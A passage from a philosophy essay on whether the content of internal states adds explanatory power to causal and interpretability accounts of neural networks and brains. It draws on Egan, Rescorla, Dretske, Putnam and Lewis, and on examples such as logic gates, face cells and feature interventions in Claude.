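Egan sets two conditions for content to belong to a scientific theory. First, scientists must distinguish internal states partly by their content, so that a change of content would change the system itself. Second, some natural relation must fix the content, rather than the scientists' wish to make their theory easy to follow. Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets them.

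Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers. Half of them concerned its shape, such as its width and the height of the eyes, and the other half its appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They found that each cell in the relevant brain regions has a list of 50 numbers of its own. Its response is the dot product of the two lists, which means that each number for the face is multiplied by the cell's corresponding number and the results are added up. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Heemskerk argues:

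1. To explain how the monkeys recognise faces, we have to distinguish shape cells from appearance cells.
2. Both kinds compute the same mathematical function, the dot product.
3. Their location does not distinguish them either, because each region contains some cells of both kinds.
4. What distinguishes them is the property of the face that they respond to, and this is their content.

Step 2 is doubtful. Suppose a face had only two numbers, s for shape and a for appearance. A shape cell with the list (1, 0) would compute s, and an appearance cell with the list (0, 1) would compute a. Both take a dot product, but they give different results for the same face, so they compute different functions. Similarly, units h₁ and h₂ in the small network described earlier each take a dot product of the inputs with a pair of weights, and their weights are enough to distinguish them.

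Heemskerk anticipates this reply. He points out that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in a cell's list, and that without knowing what they correspond to in a face, we can't see how the cell helps with recognition. But no mathematical principle determines the weights of a trained network either. And Egan would agree that we need to be told what the numbers correspond to, since she thinks that is what a gloss is for.

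To show that a change of content would change the system, Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat like a mannequin's, and that each emits a distinctive sound wherever it used to have a distinctive shape. In this scenario, the shape cells respond to these sounds. Either the monkeys can no longer recognise faces, or they recognise them in a different way. In both cases, he says, the system has changed.

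However, his definition of such a change includes any effect on how well the system performs a capacity such as recognising faces. By that standard, moving the small network from the car to the greenhouse could also change the system, because a network meant to warn about seat belts would be useless there. Egan would object that the network still computes what it computed before. The two disagree about whether a theory of the mechanism has to explain success in the world, which is the question Burge and Peacocke raised.

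For the natural relation, Heemskerk limits a cell's content to what earlier parts of the brain can detect and later parts can decode. Researchers can often decode more from neural activity than the brain does. In one study he cites, only some of the information the experimenters could decode was related to behaviour. He acknowledges that Chang and Tsao showed mainly that they themselves could decode any human face from about 200 cells, and that further tests are needed to find out whether the monkey's brain does the same. In an artificial network, an interchange intervention can test whether later layers use a difference between two states. The limit is sensible, but researchers can apply it without deciding what the states mean.

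### Proportionality

For the bird that pecks at anything red, the exact shade of the target is too specific a cause. Stephen Yablo, who gave this example in 1992, called a cause proportional to its effect if it includes enough to bring about the effect and nothing superfluous. Woodward uses a related notion in his theory of causal explanation. Defenders of content can use it as follows:

1. A good causal explanation names a cause that is neither too specific nor too general.
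2. States that differ physically or numerically can have the same content and the same effect.
3. If we name one of these states in full detail, we include differences that have no bearing on the effect.
4. If we name their shared content, we leave those differences out.
5. So the content is the better cause to name.

Neuroscience offers examples of step 2. Single neurons often respond to a mixture of things, but the pattern of activity across many neurons can remain stable across different behaviours and even different animals. *Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that such patterns are therefore proportional causes, and that an experimenter can change what the system does by changing a pattern's content.

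Steps 1 to 3 are convincing, but there is another way to leave out the irrelevant differences. In the circuit, for example, the hand-built network's hidden pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both correspond to B₁ = 0. The explanation "It answered no because B₁ was 0" is neither too specific nor too general, even if nobody knows that B₁ has anything to do with shapes.

The same answer works for different networks. If two trained networks both implement the circuit but spread B₁ over their neurons differently, no single list of neurons describes the cause in both. But each has a part that corresponds to B₁, so a single counterfactual about B₁ covers both of them.

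Content is also not always proportional. "Constantinople" and "Istanbul" name the same city, at least if we ignore its growth. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the features for the Byzantine Empire, Claude named the city "Constantinople". If a state's content is just the city it refers to, the states that lead to "Constantinople" and "Istanbul" have the same content but different effects, so content would be too general a cause to explain which name Claude produced.

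We could distinguish contents more finely, so that thinking of Constantinople differs from thinking of Istanbul. Many philosophers do this for independent reasons, since a person can know one name and not the other. But if we distinguish contents whenever the effects differ, contents will be proportional only because we have made them match the causal variables.

### Intervening on content

Michael Rescorla uses Woodward's theory of causation to dispute the idea that computation responds only to the form of its symbols. In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (2018), he holds that psychology explains behaviour by specifying how it would have differed after an intervention on psychological states. One of his examples is the visual system's assumption that objects probably move slowly. If experimenters weaken this assumption, objects appear to move faster.

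Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, applies the same theory to content. He illustrates the idea with a desire for water in 3:16's *Bayesian Models*, an interview about his work:

1. A factor is causally relevant to an outcome if we can change the outcome by intervening on that factor.
2. If someone turned my desire for water into a desire for orange juice, I would behave differently.
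3. This intervention changes the content of my desire.
4. So the content of my desire is causally relevant to my behaviour.

The intervention in step 3 changes both the content and the state that has it, so it doesn't show which change matters. Rescorla acknowledges that both change. In his example, a representation of orange juice replaces a representation of water. The following table separates the two changes for the two small networks.

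| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | Moving the network from the car to the greenhouse, where r₁ means "the soil is dry" instead of "the door is shut" | Same output for the same numbers |
| Vehicle only | Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) in the hand-built network, where both mean "the first pair differ" | Same answer |
| Both | Replacing (1, 0) with (0, 0), which means "the first pair match" | Different answer |

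The output changes only when both the content and the vehicle change. The middle row resembles the argument from proportionality, since it shows that some differences between vehicles don't affect the output. The first row is harder for Rescorla, because changing the content alone leaves the output the same.

A defender of content's explanatory role can object that it's unfair to demand a change in content alone. We can't raise the temperature of a gas while every molecule keeps moving as before, but heating a gas in a sealed container still raises its pressure. Woodward has argued that when one variable depends on another in this way, rather than as an effect depends on its cause, an experiment on the first doesn't have to hold the second fixed. The paper on patterns across many neurons uses similar reasoning to show that the patterns still have causal influence despite their dependence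 on the neurons.

The comparison with temperature works only if content depends entirely on the vehicle. Two gases whose molecules move in the same way have the same temperature wherever they are. If content depends partly on the environment, two identical networks can differ in content, as in the car and the greenhouse, but this difference has no effect on the outputs considered here.

Rescorla would not accept the car and the greenhouse as a fair test. He distinguishes systems whose workings help give their states meaning, such as people, from systems whose states have only the meanings observers assign to them. He gives digital computers as the standard example of the second kind, and agrees that content is causally irrelevant in them, because we can reinterpret their states as we like without affecting the computation. He claims causal relevance for content only in systems of the first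 kind, and only for some interventions on content.

It isn't obvious whether a trained language model's states have meanings of their own or only assigned ones. Researchers labelled the activity of Claude's Texas features only after training had produced it, and nobody had assigned it a meaning before then. But Rescorla sets aside even very sophisticated robots as a case that might be different. His argument applies to Claude's states only if they have meanings of their own, in which case exchanging "spider" for "ant" is the kind of intervention he has in mind. That experiment also changed the activations, however, so its result fits the opposing view equally well.

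Rescorla also holds that a mental representation's content is part of what makes it that representation, not a meaning added to a piece of form. On his view, it therefore makes no sense to keep a representation of water and change its content. This may be the right way to classify mental states in psychology, but in a neural network we can always say what it would mean to keep the vehicle and change the content, because the activations are numbers that we can record and restore.

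Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, argue that content can be causally relevant even if each computation is insensitive to it. They start from the fact that a single physical state can fit several formal descriptions. Shagrir had earlier argued, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, that Egan separates computation from content too sharply. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* with a device that one can interpret as an OR-gate under some input voltages and as an AND-gate under others. She grants that facts outside the device affect how it reacts, but says these are facts about what differences in voltage do to it, not about what represents what.

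### Calling a state mistaken

So far the networks have mostly given correct answers. If a network gives a wrong answer, we may want to say that it did so because one of its internal states was mistaken, and only a state with content can be mistaken. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria, which Jacqueline Harding set out in 2023, for saying that a state represents a property in a given task:

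- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the state could misrepresent the property.

Suppose the property is that two faces show the same expression. In ordinary runs of the circuit, B₂ is 1 exactly when they do, and the circuit needs this value to give the right answer. The earlier example in which someone set B₂ to 0 for two smiling faces seems to satisfy the third criterion. But in that example an experimenter produced the error. To explain the wrong answers that a network gives by itself, a defender of content needs a further argument:

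1. A network sometimes gives a wrong answer because one of its states misrepresents the input.
2. A variable in a causal model has a value, but its value does not misrepresent anything.
3. So an explanation that uses only causal models can't explain these wrong answers as mistakes.

Geiger, Harding and Icard test this idea on a network that almost implements the circuit. To put numbers to their case, suppose there are ten faces, and so 100 ordered pairs. On 99 of them, the relevant part of the network behaves exactly like B₂. But when face 3 comes before face 7, that part takes the value it normally takes for two identical faces. If the first pair match, the network then wrongly answers yes.

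It is natural to say that the network mistook the two faces for the same, but this requires us to prefer the original circuit to a more accurate one. In the more accurate circuit, the variable is 1 if the faces are the same or if face 3 comes before face 7. This circuit predicts all 100 cases, and on the definition of implementation given earlier, it is the one that the network strictly implements. According to this circuit, the state had the value it should have had.

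Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons for such a preference. The larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the original circuit an ideal that the network moves towards. The original circuit is also simpler, and a practice of ascribing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions.

Both are good reasons, but neither requires us to know what B₂ means, because simplicity is a property of the circuit and a tendency towards correction is a causal fact. A critic of content can also locate the fault by experiment. We replace the state with the value it takes for two different faces. If the network's output then matches the answer key, which can be a list of tokens, the state was responsible for the wrong answer.

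The critic can't say that the state was false. How much is lost depends on why we preferred the original circuit. If we chose it only because it is convenient for us, whether the state misrepresents anything also depends on our convenience, and content begins to look like Egan's gloss. If the network tends towards the original circuit because of how it learns, the standard for misrepresentation depends on the network and its training rather than on us.

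### Why the state has this effect

When a room cools down, its thermostat turns on the heating. The drop in temperature triggers this, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat is connected to the heating. It's connected because an electrician wired it that way. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske called causes like the temperature drop triggering causes and causes like the electrician's work structuring causes. He argued that content belongs in explanations that cite structuring causes.

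All the counterfactuals tested so far concern triggering causes. They tell us that a state led to an output in a network whose weights were already fixed. Training is what gave the weights their values, so it takes the place of the electrician. Dretske's argument then runs:

1. An internal state makes the network answer yes because of the network's weights.
2. Training gave the weights these values because the state tended to occur when a certain condition held, for example when the first pair matched.
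3. A state that acquires its role in this way, because it indicates a condition, has that condition as its content.
4. So the state's content helps to explain why it has the effect it has.

A single weight is enough to show how step 2 works. Suppose a unit's activation h is either 1 or −1, and the output is w × h, where the weight w starts at 0. The target t is 1 for yes and −1 for no. After each example, training changes the weight to

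w + 0.5 × (t − wh) × h

If h always equals t, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and continues towards 1. The unit comes to control the output because its activation agrees with the right answer. If h agrees with t only on every other example, the weight goes to 0.5, then −0.25, then about 0.38, and eventually alternates between roughly 1/3 and −1/3, so the unit never gains a steady influence.

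This gives Dretske an advantage over Rescorla, because the intervention doesn't have to change the vehicle and its content at the same time. We can change what h indicates before h has any effect by retraining the network on examples in which h no longer correlates with the answer, which produces a different weight.

But the intervention could affect the weight only through the formula, which contains h and t, and t is only a number. If people had labelled all the examples wrongly, the weight would have followed their labels and not the facts. For a language model, the targets are mostly the next tokens in texts. If all those texts had named Houston as the capital of Texas, training would have strengthened the connections that lead to "Houston". A defender can rightly answer that real texts name Austin because Austin is the capital, so the city is part of the history that shaped the weights.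 But that history affected the weights only through the texts. On the other planet, the same texts about different places would have produced the same weights.

Indicating something is also different from meaning it, because only meaning can be mistaken. A correlation during training shaped the weight, and Dretske's third step relies on a theory of content to turn that correlation into content. Someone who rejects the theory can keep the whole explanation of the weight and leave out the content.

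Still, Dretske is in a better position than those who think a state gets its content from its effects. Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *An epiphenomenalist argument against output theories of mental content*, observes that on such theories use comes before content, and argues that this leaves content with no explanatory role. If a state means "same" because it leads to the answer that goes with sameness, its meaning can hardly explain why it leads to that answer. In Dretske's account, the correlation exists before the state has its effect, so it can help explain how the effect came about.

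His argument shows that counterfactuals about a single run don't explain how a state came to have its influence. They would be the same for a trained network and for one whose weights somebody had chosen by hand, as Geiger, Harding and Icard chose theirs. The question of which correlations in the training data gave a state its influence makes sense only for the trained network. But we don't need to know how the network acquired its weights to explain why it output "yes" on this occasion.

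### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

If a bank's program refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, it may help the applicant to learn that the program would have approved the loan at £45,000. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people affected by automated decisions should receive explanations of this kind. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that researchers had been doing an equivalent calculation since 2014 for a very different purpose, to find adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

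In both cases a program starts from an input x that the network f places in class y. It then looks for the closest input x′ that the network places in another class:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y

where d measures the distance between the two inputs. For the loan, x contains the applicant's income. For an image, it contains the colour values of the pixels. The calculation is the same, but the result seems to explain the decision about the loan, while it makes the decision about the image more puzzling. Browne and Swift call this the explanatory divide.

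Wachter and colleagues suggested two reasons why adversarial examples fail to explain a network's output. The first was that research on adversarial examples used unsuitable measures of distance, which favour tiny changes to many variables over a larger change to a few. But Browne and Swift cite experiments in which changing a single pixel made a network misclassify most images, and nobody would count the colour of that pixel as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues also thought that adversarial images do not belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift reply that people have printed such images and photographed them with cheap cameras, and the network still misclassified them.

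They conclude that the difference lies in what the changed numbers mean to us. We understand income and consider it relevant to a loan, but we cannot tell from the redness of a pixel whether a picture shows a building. They then claim that explanation is impossible without semantics.

That conclusion is too strong. The sentences about the pixel and about income are both true descriptions of what the output depends on. An engineer who learns that one pixel can change the answer has learned something important about the network, but this wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to know what made the picture look like a building. The two cases may also differ in a way that doesn't involve meaning. A higher income would presumably help many applicants, while changing one pixel may work only on one image. Philosophers call a causal relation stable if it still holds when the circumstances change, and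 we could test for stability without knowing what any of the numbers mean.

Browne and Swift also use "semantics" in a weaker sense than most philosophers use "content". For them, whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably its activation correlates with what English speakers call whiskers. Egan could accept all such correlations as part of her theory.

Their argument is about changes to inputs, but they extend it to internal states with an invented example. Suppose hidden neuron 41435 usually responds to hubcaps. We might then explain that a network labelled a picture "building" because this neuron's activation was 0.32, and that it would have labelled the picture "car" if the activation had been 0.87. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation of the Dallas prompt later took much the same form, with clusters of features instead of one neuron.

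In 2020 Browne and Swift were unsure whether researchers would find such meanings in most hidden units. They mention a neuron that responds to golf balls, tennis balls and footballs, for which "sports ball" seems a fair label. Another neuron responds to cats and foxes but also to cars, so its meaning is far from clear. A researcher can still set its activation to 0.87 and record the new output as easily as with any other neuron.

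## When the meaning of a state is not fixed

Two meanings might fit a state equally well even after every possible test. We can see how this would affect a counterfactual explanation by keeping the causal variables the same and changing only the meanings people give them.

### One gate with two truth tables

A logic gate is a device that turns input voltages into an output voltage. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two inputs. Voltages from 0.2 to 0.7 are low and voltages from 1.0 to 1.5 are high, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To use the gate for logic, an engineer has to decide which range stands for 1, or "true", and which for 0, or "false".

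| First input | Second input | Output | With high as 1 | With high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage stands for 1, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high voltage stands for 0, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, but this is only a convention.

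Suppose both inputs are high, so the output is high too. The second row of the table shows that if the first input had been low, the output would have been low. Someone who reads the gate as AND would say that if the first input had been 0 instead of 1, the output would have been 0 instead of 1. Someone who reads it as OR would say the same with 0 and 1 swapped. Both are right, because they are describing the same change in voltage and the same result, and no intervention on the gate could favour one reading over the other.

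### Whether content settles what the gate computes

Mark Sprevak used a gate like this in 2010 to argue that computation requires at least some content. He argued that we can't tell which function the gate computes until we know whether a high voltage represents 1 or 0. Dewhurst points out in *Individuation Without Representation* (2016) that Oron Shagrir had reached a similar conclusion in 2001 with a more complicated device that distinguishes three ranges of voltage.

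Fresco and his co-authors give a simplified version of Shagrir's device. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. If we group middle voltages with high ones as 1, the device computes OR. If we group them with low ones as 0, it computes AND.

Here the choice of grouping does affect some counterfactuals. Suppose both inputs are high. The sentence "had the first input been in the bottom group, the output would have been in the bottom group" is then true if the bottom group contains low and middle voltages, and false if it contains only low voltages. The output would have been in the middle range in either case, but the second grouping puts that range in the top group. Counterfactuals about the three original ranges are the same under both groupings.

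*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* distinguishes mapping indeterminacy, which concerns how we group physical states into abstract ones, from content indeterminacy, which concerns how we interpret the abstract states once we have them. Shagrir's device is a case of mapping indeterminacy, because different groupings give different causal variables. The simple gate is a case of content indeterminacy, because everyone agrees that the variables have the values high and low.

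In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues that content determines the right grouping. On this view, if low and middle voltages share one content and high voltages have another, low and middle count as a single computational state. Replacing both contents with new ones does not change the grouping, as long as the same voltages still share a content. By this rule, reversing the meanings of high and low in the simple gate should not change what it computes.

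Shagrir also accepts that a system can implement a formal structure whatever its states mean, and that a computational theory need not mention their contents. But he claims that a system usually implements several structures at once, and that content determines which of them is its computation. A claim of causal abstraction is only about what a network implements, so Shagrir could accept it without attributing content to the network's states.

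Shagrir's critics want to leave content out of computation. In *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini (2008) distinguishes computational states by their functional properties, which we can specify by describing the mechanism, without mentioning meaning. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini still accepts that Shagrir's device carries out several computations, and holds that the context determines which of them is explanatory. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Frances Egan also denies that content determines what such a device computes.

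Dewhurst goes further than Piccinini and holds that the voltages alone determine the computation, whatever the context. He compares a gate like the one in the table with its mirror image, whose output is low only if both inputs are low. An engineer could use either gate for AND. But if both were in one machine, their voltages would distinguish them without anyone deciding which voltage was 1 and which was 0.

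This makes it very hard for two systems to perform the same computation. Fresco and his co-authors object that an electrical AND-gate and one that runs on water pressure would no longer compute the same function, and neither would two electrical gates with different voltage ranges. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its logical extreme, his argument might imply that no two machines ever compute the same thing, and he is unsure how best to avoid this.

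We can avoid this problem with a causal model in which each input and the output has the value a or b, without specifying which value is 1. The output is b if both inputs are b, and a otherwise. This function describes the electrical gate and the water-pressure gate equally well, and it gives all the counterfactuals in the table.

Fresco and colleagues reject a similar-looking proposal, to say that the gate computes "AND or OR". They think this is less informative than either answer alone and would encourage researchers to stop investigating too early. The description with a and b, by contrast, specifies the gate's behaviour completely and leaves out only which value counts as "true". To find out what a larger machine uses the gate for, a researcher would still have to examine the rest of the machine.

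### How far the indeterminacy reaches

Some functions don't have this indeterminacy. A NOT gate turns a high input into a low output and a low input into a high one, so it still computes NOT if we reverse the labels. A gate that outputs the majority value of its three inputs also computes the same function when the labels are reversed. Mathematicians call such functions self-dual.

Fresco and colleagues show that self-dual functions are rare. Of the 2^(2^n) functions with n binary inputs and one binary output, 2^(2^(n−1)) are self-dual. That is 4 out of 16 functions with two inputs, 16 out of 256 with three, and one in 65,536 with five. But this counts every possible function equally, and the functions that engineers or training produce may not be typical.

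The indeterminacy also affects devices whose values vary smoothly. A box might output the sum of its two input voltages, so that 1 volt and 2 volts give 3 volts. If the voltages stand for numbers, the box has added 1 and 2. If they stand for logarithms to base 10, it has multiplied 10 by 100 to get 1,000. Reducing one input by 1 volt reduces the output by 1 volt on either reading, but this means subtracting 1 on the first reading and dividing by 10 on the second. Units in a neural network also add up their inputs, so they allow the same two readings.

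### Quine, Putnam and Kripke

Philosophers had already argued that the meanings of words are indeterminate. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing can't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the expression the linguist translates as "is the same as" could also be translated as "is part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

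In the experiment that exchanged "spider" for "ant" in Claude, someone could likewise claim that the state identified with "spider" was really about undetached spider parts, and that the model then counted the legs of the animal they belonged to. The exchange would still change the answer from 8 to 6.

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), makes the problem more precise. A permutation π pairs each object with exactly one object, possibly itself, so that no two objects share a partner. We use it to reinterpret a language as follows:

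- A name that referred to x now refers to π(x).
- A predicate that was true of x is now true of π(x).

Suppose π swaps Austin and Sacramento and leaves everything else where it was. "Austin" now refers to Sacramento, but "is the capital of" now relates Sacramento to Texas and Austin to California. "Austin is the capital of Texas" is therefore still true. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, because the changes always cancel out. So even if we knew which sentences were true, this would not tell us what their words refer to. We could reinterpret Claude's features in the same way without changing the result of any experiment on them. (Putnam's separate argument that any object implements any computation is about causal variables, not their meanings.)

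Changes of meaning can also cancel out in the hand-built network for two pairs. The two hidden numbers for a pair are equal when its two members match. If someone instead reads equal values as "this pair differ" and unequal values as "this pair match", each state misrepresents its pair on every input. The network's final answer is still always correct, because it answers yes when both pairs match or both differ. We therefore can't tell whether the states mean "match" or "differ" just from what the network does with them, and we also have to look at the inputs that produce them.

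Saul Kripke raised a different problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what makes it true that they meant addition rather than quaddition. It seems to help that they would answer 125 if we asked them for 68 plus 57. Kripke replied that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what they would answer doesn't settle what they ought to answer.

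We can find out what a network would answer by running it. Suppose it stores sums in eight bits, so that after 255 it starts again from 0. Asked for 200 plus 100, it answers 44. Its states might mean ordinary addition, which would make the answer wrong, or addition that starts again from 0 after 255, which would make it right. A complete record of its runs fits both meanings. Whether the network made a mistake therefore depends on which meaning we choose, but the causal explanation is the same under either. It answered 44 because the sum went past 255, and it would have answered 250 if the second number had been 50.

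### Cats and cat-shaped things

The question that Williams and colleagues raise about cats and cat-shaped things matters when a state seems to misrepresent something. Suppose a state in an image classifier is active for every cat and also for a statue of a cat. The state misrepresents the statue if it means "cat", but represents it correctly if it means "cat-shaped thing".

On the simplest account, a state means whatever activates it, so the statue would automatically be part of its meaning and no state could ever be mistaken. Testing the network on more statues shows which objects activate the state, but not which ones should. According to some theories, the meaning depends on how the state acquired its role during evolution or training. This may help if training included statues and penalised the network for labelling them as cats. If training included only real cats, both meanings also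 fit the state's history.

In *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, Coelho Mollo thinks philosophers worry about determinate content partly because they take the comparison between internal representations and public ones too far. A road sign has a definite meaning because people agreed on one, but nobody agreed on a meaning for the classifier's state. On this view, an explanation that mentions the state's content can be useful without a precise answer to the question about cats. But an explanation still has a problem if its truth depends on that answer.

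### Constraints that narrow the choice

Philosophers have proposed constraints that an acceptable interpretation must satisfy. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis required, for example, that we credit Karl with beliefs that his evidence supports, and that his beliefs and desires make sense of his behaviour.

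Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar project for AI. An interpreter would use a network's structure, weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its environment, to work out its beliefs and goals or their closest equivalents. The interpreter would have far more evidence than Quine's linguist, who had only the speakers' behaviour.

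Lewis hoped that the constraints would leave only one good interpretation. He thought that if two interpretations were proved to satisfy them all perfectly, we would not yet have found all the constraints. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued for another constraint, naturalness. Natural properties group things that really are alike, rather than grouping them arbitrarily. When two interpretations fit equally well in other respects, we should prefer the one that assigns more natural properties. Addition is more natural than quaddition, and "is the capital of" is more natural than the same relation with Austin and Sacramento swapped.

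Putnam objected that a constraint like this is only another piece of theory, and that we could reinterpret its words too. Lewis replied that the constraint requires our words to actually refer to natural properties, not just that the sentence "our words refer to natural properties" be true on some interpretation. Lewis seems right, because a causal or natural connection doesn't depend on how we interpret our description of it.

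Naturalness still doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, since neither is more natural than the other. It is also unclear why a network's states should correspond to properties we find natural, and the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars does not seem to.

Chalmers observes that many theories of content rely on two of Harding's criteria, information and use, and that interpretability researchers already apply both. He thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use works better for such ideas but often leaves more than one meaning possible, so many theories combine the two.

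The hand-built network shows why both constraints are needed. The way the network uses a state does not determine whether the state means "match" or "differ", but the information the state carries does. In one of Chalmers's examples, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello and found activity that corresponded to a black tile on a particular square. When they replaced it with the activity for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The activity therefore satisfied both constraints, since it carried information about the tile and the network used it to choose moves.

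Chalmers would like to build on such methods to create a "thought log" that records an AI system's beliefs and goals as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) uses Quine's argument against this proposal. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy all the constraints, there is no single sequence of thoughts to record, and the log will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

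The objection mainly applies to theories on which a system's beliefs and desires are whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. Chalmers can also appeal to the information that states carry, which excludes some interpretations that rationality alone would allow. To show that a particular system's log is indeterminate, someone would have to find two interpretations that also satisfy this constraint. The gate shows that such pairs are possible, but a chess program's states have many more connections than a gate's, and either interpretation could fail at any of them.

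### A test for explanations

We can test whether an explanation depends on a choice between meanings. An assignment of meanings is admissible if it satisfies all the constraints we accept, given every fact about the system and its surroundings. An explanation passes the test if it is true on every admissible assignment. Some philosophers, including Kit Fine in a 1975 paper, treat vague words in the same way. On their view, it is true that someone is bald if they count as bald wherever we might reasonably draw the line.

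Consider the gate again with both inputs high, and suppose that both ways of reading its voltages are admissible.

| Sentence | If high means "true" | If high means "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Had the first input's voltage been low, the output voltage would have been low. | true | true |
| Had the first input not been in its "true" state, the output voltage would have been low. | true | true if "true" state is just a name for high voltage, otherwise false |
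| The output voltage was high because the first input meant "true" rather than "false". | true at best | false |

The sentence about voltages stays true when the assignment changes because nothing in it depends on the assignment. For the same reason, "had G₄ been at −2 times its value, the probability of 'Austin' would have been 6%" stays true however we reinterpret Claude's features.

The sentence about the "true" state still holds if "true" is only a name for the state, even if the state means nothing. A wiring diagram might use "true" as a name for high voltage, and an engineer could keep using the name while doubting that the voltage means anything. Keith Donnellan gave a similar example in 1966. Someone at a party asks who the man drinking a martini is, but the man has only water in his glass. The question is still about him, because the description picked him out.

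But the phrase might instead refer to whichever voltage means "true", which on the OR reading is the low voltage. The sentence is then false, because the first input was high, and so already not in its "true" state, yet the output was high. Interpretability researchers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the list of units or features that each label refers to. "Had the Texas features been inhibited" then refers to the same features even if we later decide that they are about something else.

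The claim that the output voltage was high because the first input meant "true" rather than "false" is false on the OR reading, where that input meant "false". Even on the AND reading, the claim is true only if meaning can be a cause, which many philosophers deny. The same problems apply to the claim that a network answered yes because its state meant that two shapes were the same, rather than that two lists of numbers were the same. If both meanings are admissible, this claim is false on at least one of them.

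Sometimes we can keep an explanation by making its claim about meaning less specific. In Putnam's example, the lakes on a distant planet hold a different liquid from those on Earth. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter can often use a description that fits both planets, such as "the clear liquid around here". This loses little if we only want to explain why someone goes to a lake to drink.

We can also state which assignment we are using. "With high as 1, the output was 1 and would have been 0 if the first input had been 0" is true even for someone who prefers to read high as 0. Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both numbers are correct. But once the explanation of the gate includes the assignment, it gives no more information about the gate than the explanation in terms of voltages.

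How many explanations survive depends on how strict our constraints are. If Lewis was right that they leave only one assignment of meaning, indeterminacy is no objection to a claim about what a state meant. But we would still need one of the arguments that content is explanatory to show that the output occurred because of that meaning.

### Missing evidence

Before applying the test, we have to know that the meanings are indeterminate and that we aren't just missing evidence. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model's output included a recommendation to fly to Rome to see the tower, which might suggest that the new state means "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The state could instead have a narrower meaning that concerns only what to say after certain words. If it had the broader meaning,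 we would expect the model to complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It did not, which is evidence for the narrower meaning.

Similarly, suppose researchers had recorded the Othello network only when it was black's turn. Activity that seems to mean "there is a black tile on this square" might instead mean "the player whose turn it is has a tile on this square". Recording the network on white's turns as well would distinguish these two meanings. Without those recordings, the researchers would not know what the activity meant, but it would be wrong to call its meaning indeterminate.

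No experiment on the gate can decide between the two readings, because its table already contains all four combinations of inputs and both readings fit all of them. Examining the rest of the machine might show that its designers used the gate for AND, but that would be a fact about the machine around the gate. If there is no such fact, the choice between AND and OR stays open.

Many cases fall between these two. To test whether the state in the network for two pairs follows the shapes or only the lists of numbers, a researcher could give the network two different lists for the same shape. If the network treats them as different, its state follows the lists. The state might then mean "the lists are the same" and be correct, or mean "the shapes are the same" and be mistaken because the input was misleading. The new inputs show what the state responds to, but not whether this response is an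 error.

Fresco and colleagues discuss a neuron in locusts that combines evidence and indeterminacy in the same way. The neuron uses the apparent size and speed of approaching objects to help the insect escape them. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues spent many years studying whether it adds these two quantities or multiplies them. Sums did not fit the neuron's firing rates. The researchers also found evidence that the neuron as a whole multiplies, by roughly taking logarithms of its inputs, adding them and then reversing the logarithm.

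The signals still add up at the point inside the neuron where they come together, and we can still describe this either as adding two numbers or as multiplying two other numbers whose logarithms are being added. Fresco and colleagues suggest that the surrounding parts of the neuron use the multiplication, and that other parts might use the same process for addition in a different task. They also acknowledge that if what the surrounding parts compute is indeterminate too, researchers may only be able to say what the central part computes relative to a particular reading of the others.

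## When the causal variables themselves are not fixed

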